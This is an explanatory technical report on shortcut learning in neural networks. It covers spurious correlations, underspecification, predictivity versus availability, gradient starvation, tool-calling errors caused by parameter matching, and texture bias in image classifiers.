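# Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks and Errors in Tool Calling

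## What a shortcut is and how it differs from the intended rule

Shortcut learning is the tendency of machine-learning systems to learn decision rules that give right answers on familiar data for reasons that have little to do with the task. Most of these systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a large number of numerical parameters. A training procedure adjusts the parameters until the outputs match the right answers on a set of examples. The designers supply the examples and a measure of error, but they do not write the rule itself, and training produces some rule that does well by that measure. If most photographs of cows in the training set show grass, the rule "answer *cow* where there is grass" does well in training but fails on a photograph of a cow on a beach.

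The core feature is the property that the designers want the model to use, here the look of the animal. The link between grass and the label "cow" is a spurious correlation because it holds in the training data but is not inherent to the task. A shortcut is a decision rule that relies on a spurious correlation, so it works on data like the training data and fails when the correlation no longer holds. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) treats the correlation as a property of a dataset and the shortcut as a property of a model, since a model may ignore a correlation in its training data. Some spurious correlations exist in the world, such as the one between waterbirds and water. Others come from how people collected the data, as when only the waterbird pictures carry a photographer's signature.

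In statistics, a spurious correlation is one that is not causal. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, found very few machine-learning papers that apply this test. Most use other criteria: whether the correlation is relevant to the task, holds up on new data, resembles what a person would use, or does harm. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that the field still has no single formal definition of a shortcut feature.

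### Four nested sets of rules

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives the most widely used account of shortcuts and brought many separate failures under that name. It classifies decision rules by the tests they pass. Most possible rules are useless, but some give the right answers on the training examples. Some of these fit only the quirks of those examples; a lookup table of the training images is the extreme case. A smaller set also passes an i.i.d. ("independent and identically distributed") test, which uses fresh examples from the same distribution as the training data. Researchers usually create this test by splitting one collection at random. A shortcut is a rule that passes the i.i.d. test but fails an out-of-distribution (o.o.d.) test, where the data differ from the training data in some systematic way. The intended rule passes both.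 Geirhos and colleagues concede that which rule counts as intended is "in the eye of the beholder", and researchers dispute how far the notion can be relied on.

Geirhos and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training images stars appear only in the top right or bottom left quarter and moons only in the top left or bottom right. Moons are also smaller than stars. Several rules are therefore available:

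| Rule | Training images | i.i.d. test | Positions randomised | Sizes randomised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Star" if there is any white pixel | fails | fails | fails | fails |
| Lookup table of training images | passes | fails | fails | fails |
| Decide by location | passes | passes | fails | passes |
| Count the white pixels | passes | passes | passes | fails |
| Decide by shape | passes | passes | passes | passes |

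An o.o.d. test catches only the shortcuts whose correlation it breaks. Randomising the positions does nothing to a rule that counts pixels.

The researchers made 4,000 training images of 200 by 200 pixels, half with a star and half with a moon, and trained a fully connected network on them. In such a network, every unit takes input from every unit in the previous layer, so each pixel position has its own adjustable weights. The network classified all the training images correctly. On 2,000 new images, in which either shape could appear anywhere, its accuracy was 51.0%. A rule based only on location would score about the same, because a star that can appear anywhere falls in a "star" quarter half of the time.

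A convolutional network trained on the same images scored 100% on both sets. This design applies the same small filters across the whole picture and averages their responses before the final decision, so absolute position has little effect on the result. The two networks learned different rules despite having the same data and training objective, so the data alone do not determine the rule. Counting white pixels would also have earned 100%, so the test does not show that the convolutional network decides by shape.

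### Why an i.i.d. test cannot separate the rules

The location rule and the shape rule give the same answer on every image from the training distribution, so both would score 100% even on a million i.i.d. test images. More generally, the accuracies of two rules on a distribution can differ by no more than the probability that the rules disagree on an input from it, because each input on which they agree affects both accuracies equally. Nothing in the training images indicates that the designers meant shape, either.

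D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, showed that the problem also occurs outside toy examples. They call a training pipeline underspecified if it could return many predictors with about equally good i.i.d. scores. From genetic data on a mostly British population, they built 1,000 predictors of the pressure inside the eye. The predictors differed only in which genetic variant represented each cluster of closely correlated variants. All of them did about equally well on the British test set. Their performance varied much more on participants classed as non-British, and their ranks on the two tests were only weakly correlated, with a rank correlation of 0.135, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

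In a harder case, the spurious feature adds real information during training. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on ink marks doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The doctors may have known things the picture does not show, so the best possible i.i.d. score requires using the ink. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) bases its definition on this case. A feature is spurious if, once the core feature is known, it still carries information about the answer in training but not in deployment. By that definition, the location of the stars would not be spurious, because shape alone determines every answer. The definition based on i.i.d. and o.o.d. tests covers both cases, and this report uses it.

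Animal psychologists call the same problem unintended cue learning. Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that seemed to find their way through a maze by subtle differences in colour, even though rats have poor colour vision. The rats were smelling the paint, and when the experimenters controlled for smell, which amounts to an o.o.d. test, the ability disappeared. The Gradient's *Shortcuts*, a popular version by three of the same researchers, places the experiment in a laboratory at the University of Oxford. The story comes from a personal communication in the early 1990s, not a published study, so it illustrates the idea but is weak evidence for it.

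### Groups and counterfactual pairs

In the star-and-moon images, location always matches category. Most real datasets contain exceptions, and researchers can score a model on those separately. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, group examples by both label and spurious feature. Their Waterbirds dataset combines photographs of waterbirds and landbirds with backgrounds of land or water, which makes four groups. Of the 4,795 training images, only 56 show a waterbird on land.

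*Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) defines average accuracy as the mean of the group accuracies, weighted by each group's share of the training data. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest of the group accuracies. After standard training, the Waterbirds network of Sagawa and colleagues reached 97.3% on average and 60.0% on its worst group. The training set has 56 images of waterbirds on land, 1.2% of the total, so because of the weighting, a model could misclassify every picture of a waterbird on land and lose little more than one point of average accuracy.

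To form the groups for this measure, someone must already suspect the spurious feature. A low score on a rare group also does not prove that the model relied on the feature, because the images in that group may be harder for some other reason. Counterfactual pairs, which are two inputs that differ only in the feature under test, give more direct evidence of the cause. For instance, if the model's answer changes when the same star is moved from the top right to the top left, the location caused the change.

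For text, a person has to make the edits. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid crowd workers to turn negative film reviews positive and positive ones negative without making unnecessary changes. The edits changed the core feature but kept incidental ones, such as the film's genre. A small language network trained on unedited reviews scored 79.3% on the originals and 55.7% on the revised versions, where guessing would give about 50%.

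The reverse edit removes a surface feature and keeps the meaning, so a model that decides by meaning should give the same answer as before. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) used this edit to find out which correlations in a dataset a model exploits. Their main dataset, MNLI, consists of sentence pairs labeled by whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. The odds of the label "contradiction" are 2.86 times as high when the word "never" is present, but this ratio doesn't show whether a model uses the word. To test that, they had a language model edit the pattern out and used a program to check that it was gone. Another language model confirmed that the meaning had survived, and they then measured how far the classifier's prediction moved. Nine of ten candidate features met the test for influencing BERT, an early language model, but only six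 did for its close relative RoBERTa, although both had trained on the same examples. Where several patterns occur together, the default edit removes more than one at once, so the effect can't be cleanly attributed to a single feature.

### Tool calls and the decision to decline

The same vocabulary applies to language models that use tools. A language model only produces text. To let it look up the weather or issue a refund, a developer adds tool definitions to its input, each with a name, a description and a list of parameters. OpenAI's developer guide, *Function calling*, gives the example of a tool named get_weather with the parameter "location". When a user asks about the weather in Paris, the model outputs a tool call, which is structured text that names get_weather and sets the location to Paris. The developer's program runs the function and returns the result, which the model uses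 to write its reply. By default the model may call no tool, one or several, so each request also requires choosing whether to call one at all.

*When2Call* (Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara, 2025) distinguishes calling a tool from three ways of declining to call one: answering directly, asking a follow-up question, and saying that the model cannot help with the tools it has. In one example, a model with access to a database of student records receives a question about grades, which is related to the tool's subject but which the tool cannot answer. The paper also notes that public training sets contain many examples of calling a tool and far fewer of not calling one.

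*Do LLMs Know Tool Irrelevance?* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives a sharper example. A user asks whether a Spider-Man game is on sale in the Canadian PlayStation Store, but the only available tool checks sales of Nintendo Switch games. The tool's parameters are the game's title and the region, and the request contains one detail for each, "Spider-Man" and "Canadian". Such details are called query attributes, and a one-to-one match between them and the parameters is called structural alignment. The tool is still irrelevant, because checking Nintendo Switch sales does not serve the user's goal. Calling it because the details fit is an attribute-matching error, which Liu and colleagues found to be common in the models they tested.

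An invented example shows how training data could favour a rule of this kind. Suppose 1,000 training cases, each with one request and one tool:

| Tool | Parameters fit | Cases | Right action | "Call if the tool is relevant" | "Call if the parameters fit" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant | yes | 500 | call | right | right |
| Irrelevant | no | 495 | decline | right | right |
| Irrelevant | yes | 5 | decline | right | wrong |

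The rule "call if the parameters fit" is right in 995 cases, or 99.5%, so its expected score on an i.i.d. test is also 99.5%, compared with 100% for the intended rule. That half-point difference is easy to overlook in a model that also makes ordinary mistakes, and more than a third of i.i.d. tests with 200 cases would contain no case where the two rules disagree. Worst-group accuracy makes the difference clear, because the parameter rule scores 0% on irrelevant tools whose parameters fit. It would also score 0% on a test made only of such tools. The tool invocation rate on that test, which is the share of cases in which the model starts a call, would be 100%, and so would the error rate, because every tool in the test is irrelevant.

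In the invented data, the parameters of every relevant tool fit the request. In practice, users often leave out something a relevant tool requires, and the model should then ask a follow-up question. Parameter fit therefore has a proper role in tool calling, unlike location in the stars and moons example, because it affects whether the model can fill in a call. But a Switch tool can't answer a PlayStation question even if its parameters fit. A counterfactual pair would separate the intended rule from the parameter rule here as well. If we keep the PlayStation request and delete the region parameter from the Switch tool, the model should decline both before and after the deletion, whereas the parameter rule produces a call before it and none after.

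## Why training favours features that are easy to extract

In the star-and-moon images, location and shape both gave the right answer every time, so reliability can't explain why the fully connected network learned location. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) separates two properties that affect whether a model uses a feature. Predictivity is how reliably the feature indicates the right answer in the training data. Availability is how easily a model can extract the feature from the input. In the paper's experiments, the shortcut is less predictive than the core feature but more available.

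### Varying predictivity and availability separately

To change one property without the other, Hermann and colleagues generated artificial data. Each example has a label y, either +1 or −1, and two hidden numbers, z_s for the shortcut and z_c for the core feature. Each number follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on μ when the label is +1 and on −μ when it is −1. Its predictivity is the probability that its sign matches the label's. A larger μ moves the two classes further apart and so raises the predictivity. A μ of 1.036 gives a predictivity of 0.85, and a μ of 1.282 gives 0.90.

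The model does not receive the hidden numbers themselves. It receives a list of 100 values, x, which mixes them:

x = α_s z_s w_s + α_c z_c w_c

Here w_s and w_c are random directions of length 1, and the factors α_s and α_c set the amplification of each feature. High amplification corresponds to a feature that repeats across many input values or varies over a wide range. Availability also depends on nesting, the number of random nonlinear layers a feature passes through before it enters the sum. A model has to undo those layers to recover the feature. Neither amplification nor nesting changes how well the hidden number predicts the label.

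The shortcut carries information in these data, so some use of it is correct. Hermann and colleagues therefore compared each model with the statistically optimal classifier. They ran both on a grid of 900 combinations of the hidden numbers and measured how closely the answers followed the signs of z_s and z_c. Reliance on the shortcut is the measure for z_s minus the measure for z_c. Shortcut bias is the model's reliance minus the optimal classifier's, on a scale from −1 to +1.

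When both features had a predictivity of 0.90, trained networks relied more on the one with the higher amplification. When the shortcut was amplified enough, they relied more on it even when it was less predictive. In a test where the shortcut had a predictivity of 0.85 and an extreme 64 times the core feature's amplification, the bias grew with the number of layers. The bias was also larger in networks with nonlinear units than in networks with only linear units. One of the nonlinear units was the ReLU, which passes on positive inputs and replaces negative ones with zero.

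The effect also appeared in images, at a smaller ratio. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square whose colours encoded the two hidden numbers, and varied availability by resizing the shapes. ResNet-18, a standard image network, relied too heavily on the larger circle even when the smaller square was more predictive. Size may help explain why texture and background, which cover much of a photograph, often become shortcuts.

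### The first step of training

A short calculation shows where the advantage of an amplified feature comes from. Take a linear classifier, whose output is a weighted sum of the inputs, f(x) = θ·x, and set all its weights θ to zero. The usual training objective for two classes is the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−y f(x))), the two-class form of cross-entropy. Gradient descent lowers this loss by moving the weights a small distance in the direction of steepest decrease. At the start every output is zero, and each example pulls the weights in the direction ½yx. The average of y times a hidden number is μ, so if w_s and w_c are orthogonal, a step of size η gives

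θ = (η/2)(α_s μ_s w_s + α_c μ_c w_c)

and the output becomes

f(x) = (η/2)(α_s² μ_s z_s + α_c² μ_c z_c).

Amplification is squared because it increases both the new weight and the input that the weight multiplies. Suppose the core feature has a predictivity of 0.90 and an amplification of 1, and the shortcut has a predictivity of 0.85 and an amplification of 4. The shortcut's coefficient is then proportional to 16 × 1.036 = 16.6, and the core feature's to 1.282. Per unit of the hidden numbers, the shortcut's contribution to the output at first grows about 13 times as fast as the core feature's. With equal amplification, it would grow about 0.8 times as fast.

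A linear classifier loses this bias later in training. The best coefficients for z_s and z_c do not depend on amplification, since a small weight can offset a large input. Hermann and colleagues gave the two features a correlation of 0.6 within each class, so the best coefficient for the shortcut is about 0.4 times the core feature's. Because the bell curves overlap, no linear rule gets every example right in a large enough sample, and the logistic loss then has a single lowest point. When the weight on the shortcut is too large, the examples that the shortcut gets wrong produce larger errors, and training reduces the weight.

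The correction relies on the loss being a convex, or bowl-shaped, function of the weights. In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis (2026) contrasts this with the loss of a neural network, which is generally nonconvex, so training can stop in a valley that is not the lowest. Early training steps also change the network's hidden units, which determine the features available to later steps.

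Hermann and colleagues support the contrast with a mathematical argument. They consider a two-layer network so wide that training it approximates kernel regression, which makes predictions from a fixed measure of similarity between inputs, in this case the neural tangent kernel. They then calculate how much the learned function changes when each feature is rescaled slightly. With linear units, the kernel yields a single function, and rescaling a feature only multiplies that function by a constant, so neither feature has more influence by this test. With ReLU units, the kernel yields two functions, and rescaling changes their proportions. The shortcut then has more influence whenever α_s μ_s is greater than α_c μ_c. For predictivities of 0.85 and 0.90, an amplification ratio above 1.282/1.036, or about 1.24, is enough.

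The proof assumes that each class forms a tight cluster, and it replaces the ReLU kernel with a simpler approximation. The difference between the features first appears in a ninth derivative, so the result shows the direction of the bias but gives little indication of its size. The linear half of the result is weaker than it sounds, because the single function that the linear kernel yields weights the hidden numbers by α²μ, as the first gradient step does. That function counts as unbiased only because bias is measured by the effect of further rescaling. The experiments are therefore better evidence than the proof that linear models end up close to the optimum.

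### Simplicity bias and gradient starvation

Several earlier studies had found that networks can ignore a useful feature when an easier one is present. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) joined handwritten digits from MNIST to small colour photographs from CIFAR-10. Every image in one class had a zero above a car, and every image in the other had a one above a truck, so either half was enough to tell the classes apart. GoogLeNet, an image network, reached 95.4% accuracy when it trained on the vehicles alone.

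Four image networks trained on the joined pictures classified them perfectly. When the researchers swapped the digits at random between images, the outputs changed with the digits, but swapping the vehicles hardly affected them. The networks had learned to ignore the vehicles, even though the vehicles alone would have been almost enough to classify the images. Shah and colleagues call the tendency to find simple rules "simplicity bias" and describe this case as extreme.

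The digits predicted the class perfectly in that experiment, so relying on them did not lower i.i.d. test accuracy. In a further experiment, Shah and colleagues made the simple feature less predictive than the complex ones. They measured simplicity by the number of straight pieces that a decision boundary needs. In their artificial data, a single cut on one input value classified 95% of examples correctly. Each of several other values predicted the class perfectly, but the two classes alternated in seven bands along it, so a rule needed six cuts. Fully connected networks used only the 95% feature and scored about 95% on an i.i.d. test. Without that feature, the same networks learned the banded ones from the same number of examples and scored 100%. Relying on a simple feature can therefore lower i.i.d. accuracy as well as o.o.d. accuracy.

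With the logistic loss, a feature that a network learns early can slow the learning of others. An example's margin, y f(x), is positive when the answer is right and grows with the model's confidence in the right answer. Each example contributes to the gradient in proportion to 1/(1 + e^margin), which is 0.5 at a margin of 0 and 0.0067 at a margin of 5, about 75 times less. Once the shortcut has brought most examples to a high margin, they contribute almost nothing to further learning, including that of the core feature.

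*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect gradient starvation and described a case in which frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) extended the idea to features of different strength. They trained a small network to separate two crescents of points. When no straight line could separate the crescents, the network learned a curved boundary that used both horizontal and vertical position. Shifting the crescents slightly to open a narrow straight gap between them made the network use horizontal position alone. Longer training, a different optimiser and several standard forms of regularisation did not restore the curved boundary.

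They define one feature as starving another if strengthening the first reduces the trained network's response to the second. They proved that this happens under cross-entropy in a network near the kernel limit, when two features differ in strength and their learning is weakly coupled. Hermann and colleagues point out that "strength" in this theory combines predictivity with availability, so the theory can't show which of the two is responsible.

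### Shortcuts when the core feature is perfect

In the data of Hermann and colleagues, even the core feature is wrong 10% of the time, so the shortcut adds some information. In Waterbirds, the bird's body determines the label, so the background adds nothing. Training produces shortcuts in such tasks too. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) traced them to cross-entropy's tendency towards large margins.

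The logistic loss falls as margins grow but never reaches zero. If a linear rule classifies every training example correctly, scaling up its weights always lowers the loss further. The loss therefore has no minimum, and the correction that works for overlapping classes no longer applies. Instead, gradient descent approaches the direction of the maximum-margin classifier, which is the rule that gives every example a margin of at least 1 with the smallest sum of squared weights.

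That criterion favours features with large values. In an invented example, the core feature equals the label, +1 or −1, and the shortcut is +10 or −10, with the right sign on all but 10 training examples. The other 3,000 inputs are random noise. A rule based on the core feature needs a weight of 1, so its sum of squared weights is 1. A rule based on the shortcut needs a weight of only 0.1, which adds 0.01 to the sum and gives every example a margin of 1 except the 10 exceptions, which have a margin of −1. The rule can raise those 10 margins by 2 each by using the noise particular to those examples, in effect memorising them. Spread over 3,000 inputs, the noise weights add only about 0.013. They also disturb the margins of the other examples, which raises the total somewhat, but it stays far below 1, so the criterion favours the shortcut with memorised exceptions over the core feature.

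Puli and colleagues observed this pattern in a linear model with 1,000 training examples and 300 inputs. The shortcut had ten times the scale of the core feature and agreed with the label in 90% of the training examples but 10% of the test examples. The model classified all the training examples correctly but fewer than 40% of the test examples. Its accuracy was about 90% on test examples where the shortcut gave the right answer and about 30% on the others, because the noise it had memorised in training did not recur in the test examples.

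They also proved that the maximum-margin classifier depends more on the shortcut than on the core feature when the exceptions make up less than a tenth of a large training set, there are enough noise inputs relative to the number of exceptions, and the shortcut's scale is large enough. The result can hold even when the model has fewer weights than training examples. If every example must instead have the same margin, the classifier can use only the core feature, because any weight on the shortcut raises some margins and lowers others. Some loss functions apply this by penalising margins above a set level. Pezeshki and colleagues arrived at a similar remedy, which penalises large outputs.

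A linear model can therefore end up with a shortcut, although the comparison between linear and nonlinear networks might seem to rule this out. The outcome depends on the data as well as the architecture. The model may keep its early bias if a linear rule fits every example, but it corrects the bias if no linear rule does.

### A proof for a nonlinear network

Kernel theories treat a network's features as fixed, but real networks change theirs during training. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) drop this assumption in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*. In their data, every input is +1 or −1, and the label is +1 when the first two inputs differ (the exclusive-or, or XOR). Neither of these two inputs alone gives any information about the label. A third input, the shortcut, equals the label in all but a fraction λ of examples. The remaining inputs are random.

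They analysed a two-layer ReLU network trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which calculates each step from a batch of examples instead of the whole dataset. Every batch was new, so the network, unlike the model of Puli and colleagues, could not memorise exceptions. The proof applies when λ shrinks faster than 1/log d as the number of inputs d grows. After as many steps as the network would need to learn XOR alone, its accuracy approaches 100% on examples that fit the shortcut and 0% on the exceptions.

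In the proof, both features can grow exponentially at first, but the shortcut gets an additional push that is larger by a factor of about √d, so it becomes large much sooner. Once it dominates, typical examples reach a high margin γ and the XOR feature's growth shrinks roughly in proportion to e^(−γ), which is gradient starvation in a network that learns its own features.

If λ stays constant, the exceptions can eventually stop the shortcut's growth. With 10% exceptions, growth stops when the model gives the shortcut's answer a probability of 90%, which corresponds to a margin of 2.2. The exceptions still produce large errors at that point, which can drive the model to learn XOR. In simplified equations for a single hidden unit, the XOR feature then grows at the rate 2λ(1 − λ) log((1 − λ)/λ). This rate is 0.40 for 10% exceptions and 0.09 for 1%, so the model learns XOR more slowly when exceptions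 are rarer. In simulations with 100 inputs and enough exceptions, LaBonte and Muthukumar saw some hidden units learn XOR while others kept the shortcut. They have no full proof for this case.

Longer training does not reliably help when the data contains no exceptions to the shortcut. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (Tsoy and Konstantinov, 2024) proved that when two-layer networks start from very small weights, the hidden units that matter soon cluster around a few directions, whose number does not depend on the network's width. On XOR-like data, under an assumption checked only by experiment, the bias becomes stronger late in training. Experiments on the joined digits and vehicles also supported the idea that features from the middle of training transfer better to other data than features from the end. In those pictures the digit never contradicts the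 vehicle, so once a network has learned to rely on the digit, no errors remain that could correct it.

Batch size may also matter. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* gives a theory in which training on the full dataset at each step mainly develops the shortcut, while training on small random batches mainly develops the core feature. The theory assumes that the network already contains a separate subnetwork for each. In an experiment with coloured digits, the network learned colour before digit shape, and smaller batches reduced the shortcut bias. The proof for XOR also concerns SGD, but it does not contradict this theory because it requires batches so large that their random variation has little effect.

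### When a learned shortcut makes room for the core feature

Even if exceptions drive the learning of the core feature, having as many as possible is not always best. Chou and Hoang (2026) report a case of this in *When Data Imbalance Helps*. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to classify the sum of five whole numbers from 0 to 19 as odd or even. The shortcut was to check whether the largest number was odd or even. They counted a run as successful if, at any checkpoint, the network correctly classified all 2,048 examples in a test set where the shortcut was always wrong.

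| Training examples that fit the shortcut | One layer, one attention head | Two layers, two attention heads |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 of 30 runs | 0 of 30 runs |
| 70% | 2 of 30 runs | 13 of 30 runs |
| 90% | 0 of 30 runs | 23 of 30 runs |

Chou and Hoang propose shortcut saturation as the explanation. Once the network has learned the shortcut, the examples that fit it have almost no loss left, and the exceptions provide most of the remaining training signal. Suppose the network gives the shortcut's answer a probability of 90%. Its error is then 0.1 on an example that fits and 0.9 on an exception, a ratio of 9 to 1. The measured ratio was 8.8 in the one-layer, one-head networks, which stayed on the shortcut, and averaged 16.8 in the two-layer, two-head ones. A stronger signal from the exceptions is therefore not enough for a network to learn the core rule, since the networks that failed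 had it too. Chou and Hoang suggest that a second layer gives the network the capacity to learn the core rule without first giving up the shortcut, but they did not test this by intervening in the networks.

The shortcut carries no information at 50%, so the two-layer network failed there because it did not learn the sum, not because it relied on the shortcut. Imbalance may help by making a hard problem easier to start learning. In an easier version with numbers from 0 to 10, the two-layer, two-head network succeeded in every run even at 50%.

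The benefit of depth is less consistent than the benefit of imbalance. In a variant where the task was to find the remainder of the sum after division by 3, a one-layer network succeeded in 50% of runs and the best two-layer network in 27%. Success was sometimes temporary. With stronger weight decay, a penalty on large weights, 21 of 30 two-layer, two-head runs succeeded at the 90% setting, but 15 of those 21 later fell back close to the shortcut. The experiments show that a network can still learn the core rule after learning a shortcut, but they don't justify adding spurious correlations to a dataset.

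### When more data helps

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, offer a way to predict how the balance changes with the size of the training set. They treat learning as compression. To send someone the labels of a dataset whose inputs that person already has, one can send a rule and then the information needed to correct its predictions. The total cost is

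length of the rule in bits + number of examples × average cost per label.

The theory predicts that a network will learn the rule with the lowest total. A short rule has the advantage in a small dataset, but in a large one a longer rule can have a lower total if it is more accurate.

Suppose a shortcut takes 20 bits to describe and is wrong 10% of the time, while the core rule takes 500 bits and is wrong 1% of the time. Given a rule with error rate e, encoding each label takes −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e) bits. This gives 0.469 bits for the shortcut and 0.081 for the core rule, a difference of 0.388 bits per example. The core rule takes 480 more bits to describe, so the total description using it becomes shorter after 480/0.388, or about 1,240, examples.

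Now add a rule that also uses marks left by each source of the data, such as the photographers' signatures on pictures of waterbirds. Let it take 3,000 bits and be wrong 0.5% of the time in training. The total costs in bits are then:

| Training examples | Shortcut | Core rule | Core rule plus source marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | **67** | 508 | 3,005 |
| 1,000 | **489** | 581 | 3,045 |
| 10,000 | 4,710 | **1,308** | 3,454 |
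| 100,000 | 46,920 | 8,579 | **7,541** |

A training set of about 1,240 to 70,700 examples favours the core rule. A larger set favours a rule that does better on an i.i.d. test but may fail on pictures from a new source. Marty and colleagues conclude that limiting the amount of data can sometimes protect against complex spurious features.

They tested the theory on handwritten digits with added colours and watermarks. The task was to tell small digits from large ones, with colour as a simple spurious feature and the watermarks as a complex one. For each configuration, they calculated the dataset size at which the theory predicts a change of rule and compared it with the size at which trained networks changed the feature they mainly relied on. The correlation between the predicted and observed sizes was 0.976. However, the networks changed gradually, whereas the theory predicts a sudden switch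 because each of its candidate rules uses a separate set of features.

Marty and colleagues estimated the lengths in that test by training networks on one feature at a time and adding up the excess loss before each network had learned it, so the lengths are not independent of training. A "short" rule is therefore one that a network learns from few examples, which is close to what Hermann and colleagues mean by an available feature. The theory predicts well which feature a network will rely on when several are present, but it does not explain why some features are easier to learn.

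In the case with 1,240 examples, more data helps because the shortcut makes errors that the core rule avoids. If the shortcut were wrong only 1.5% of the time, the core rule would need about 15,200 examples to give a shorter total description than the shortcut. If the shortcut were never wrong in training, as with location in the star-and-moon images, the core rule would give the longer description however many i.i.d. examples were added. Only examples that break the correlation, such as stars in a "moon" quarter, could change that.

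Even with enough exceptions to the shortcut, training may not find the rule that compresses the data best. The compression theory describes an ideal learner, but gradient descent has to reach the rule in small steps. The proof for XOR gives conditions under which it does not do so in the time that XOR alone would take. Pretraining on a large and varied body of data may make the core rule easier to reach. If it reduced the core rule in the example from 500 to 100 bits and left the shortcut at 20, the crossover would fall from about 1,240 examples to about 206. Pretraining can also make complex spurious features easier to learn, and then the upper end of the range would fall too.

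## Backgrounds and textures in image models, and training methods against them

Three studies from 2018 and 2019 became the standard evidence that image networks use backgrounds, incidental marks and textures as shortcuts.

### Cows, hospitals and textures

In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) submitted photographs of cows to a commercial image-labelling service. The service labelled a cow in an Alpine pasture "cow" with 0.99 confidence, but "cow" was not among its five most confident labels for cows on a beach. These few pictures only illustrate the problem. The main experiment used camera traps, fixed cameras that passing animals set off. A network misclassified about 19% of new images from the camera locations in its training data and about 41% of images from other locations. New locations also differ in lighting and viewing angle, so background may account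 for only part of the increase.

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, trained networks on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital. About 34% of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of the NIH X-rays. The study measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without it. A network trained on both sources scored 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two sources and 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana University. Ranking the X-rays only by the pneumonia rate at their source would have scored 0.861 on the pooled NIH and Mount Sinai data.

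The networks could certainly have used the source in this way. A network trained to identify the source was right for more than 99.9% of the X-rays, using clues that included metal tokens in the images, which differ between hospitals. Zech and colleagues also varied the correlation by choosing subsets of the data. When the pneumonia rates of the two sources differed tenfold, the i.i.d. score improved, but there was no similar gain at Indiana.

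In the third study, *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2019) made pictures whose shape and texture belong to different categories, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. They used neural style transfer, which redraws one picture with the surface patterns of another. People and networks sorted these cue-conflict images into 16 categories. Shape bias is the share of shape answers among all answers that match either the shape or the texture, and for people it was about 96%. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) reports a shape bias of 21.4% for ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, after training on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs.

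The same architecture can learn to use shape. ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 81.4% after training on a version of ImageNet in which style transfer had removed the original textures. Its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs was 60.3%, compared with 76.0% after standard training, so texture carries information about the category in those photographs.

### Two ways to measure reliance on texture

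Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute the conclusion many researchers drew from the cue-conflict images. Style transfer copies colours and pieces of contour along with the texture, so a model's "texture" answer may depend on those instead. It also spreads the texture over the background, while the shape fills only part of the picture. Participants in the original experiment answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have steered them towards shape.

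Burgert and colleagues weakened one feature at a time and measured how much accuracy remained, instead of using a forced choice. They disrupted global shape by cutting each picture into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffling the pieces, and local shape (the form of an object's parts) by doing the same with a 6 by 6 grid. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but preserves strong edges, and removed colour by converting the pictures to greyscale. Twenty people and a range of networks classified versions of the same 800 pictures. The table gives accuracy on the altered pictures as a share of accuracy on the originals.

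| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| CLIP, trained on pictures with captions | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

A cue-conflict test and a suppression test can disagree even for the same network, because the first compares the weights of two features and the second checks whether the network can do without one of them. Suppose a network adds up evidence for each category, and in an ordinary photograph of a cat, the texture contributes 3 points for "cat" and the shape contributes 2. If the cat is given elephant skin, the texture contributes 3 points for "elephant" and the shape still contributes 2 for "cat", so the network answers "elephant" and shows a texture bias. If a filter instead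 removes the texture from the ordinary photograph, the shape's 2 points are still enough for the network to answer "cat", so accuracy does not fall.

The suppressions also differed in strength. By the image measures that Burgert and colleagues used to check their method, a nearly identical filter left 52% of the texture, but the 6 by 6 shuffle left only 18% of the shape. Some of the difference between 80% and 28% may therefore reflect how much of each feature they removed. Shuffling also creates false edges where the pieces meet. A ResNet-50 had classified most of the pictures with high confidence, so the networks may have been able to lose more evidence than usual and still classify them correctly.

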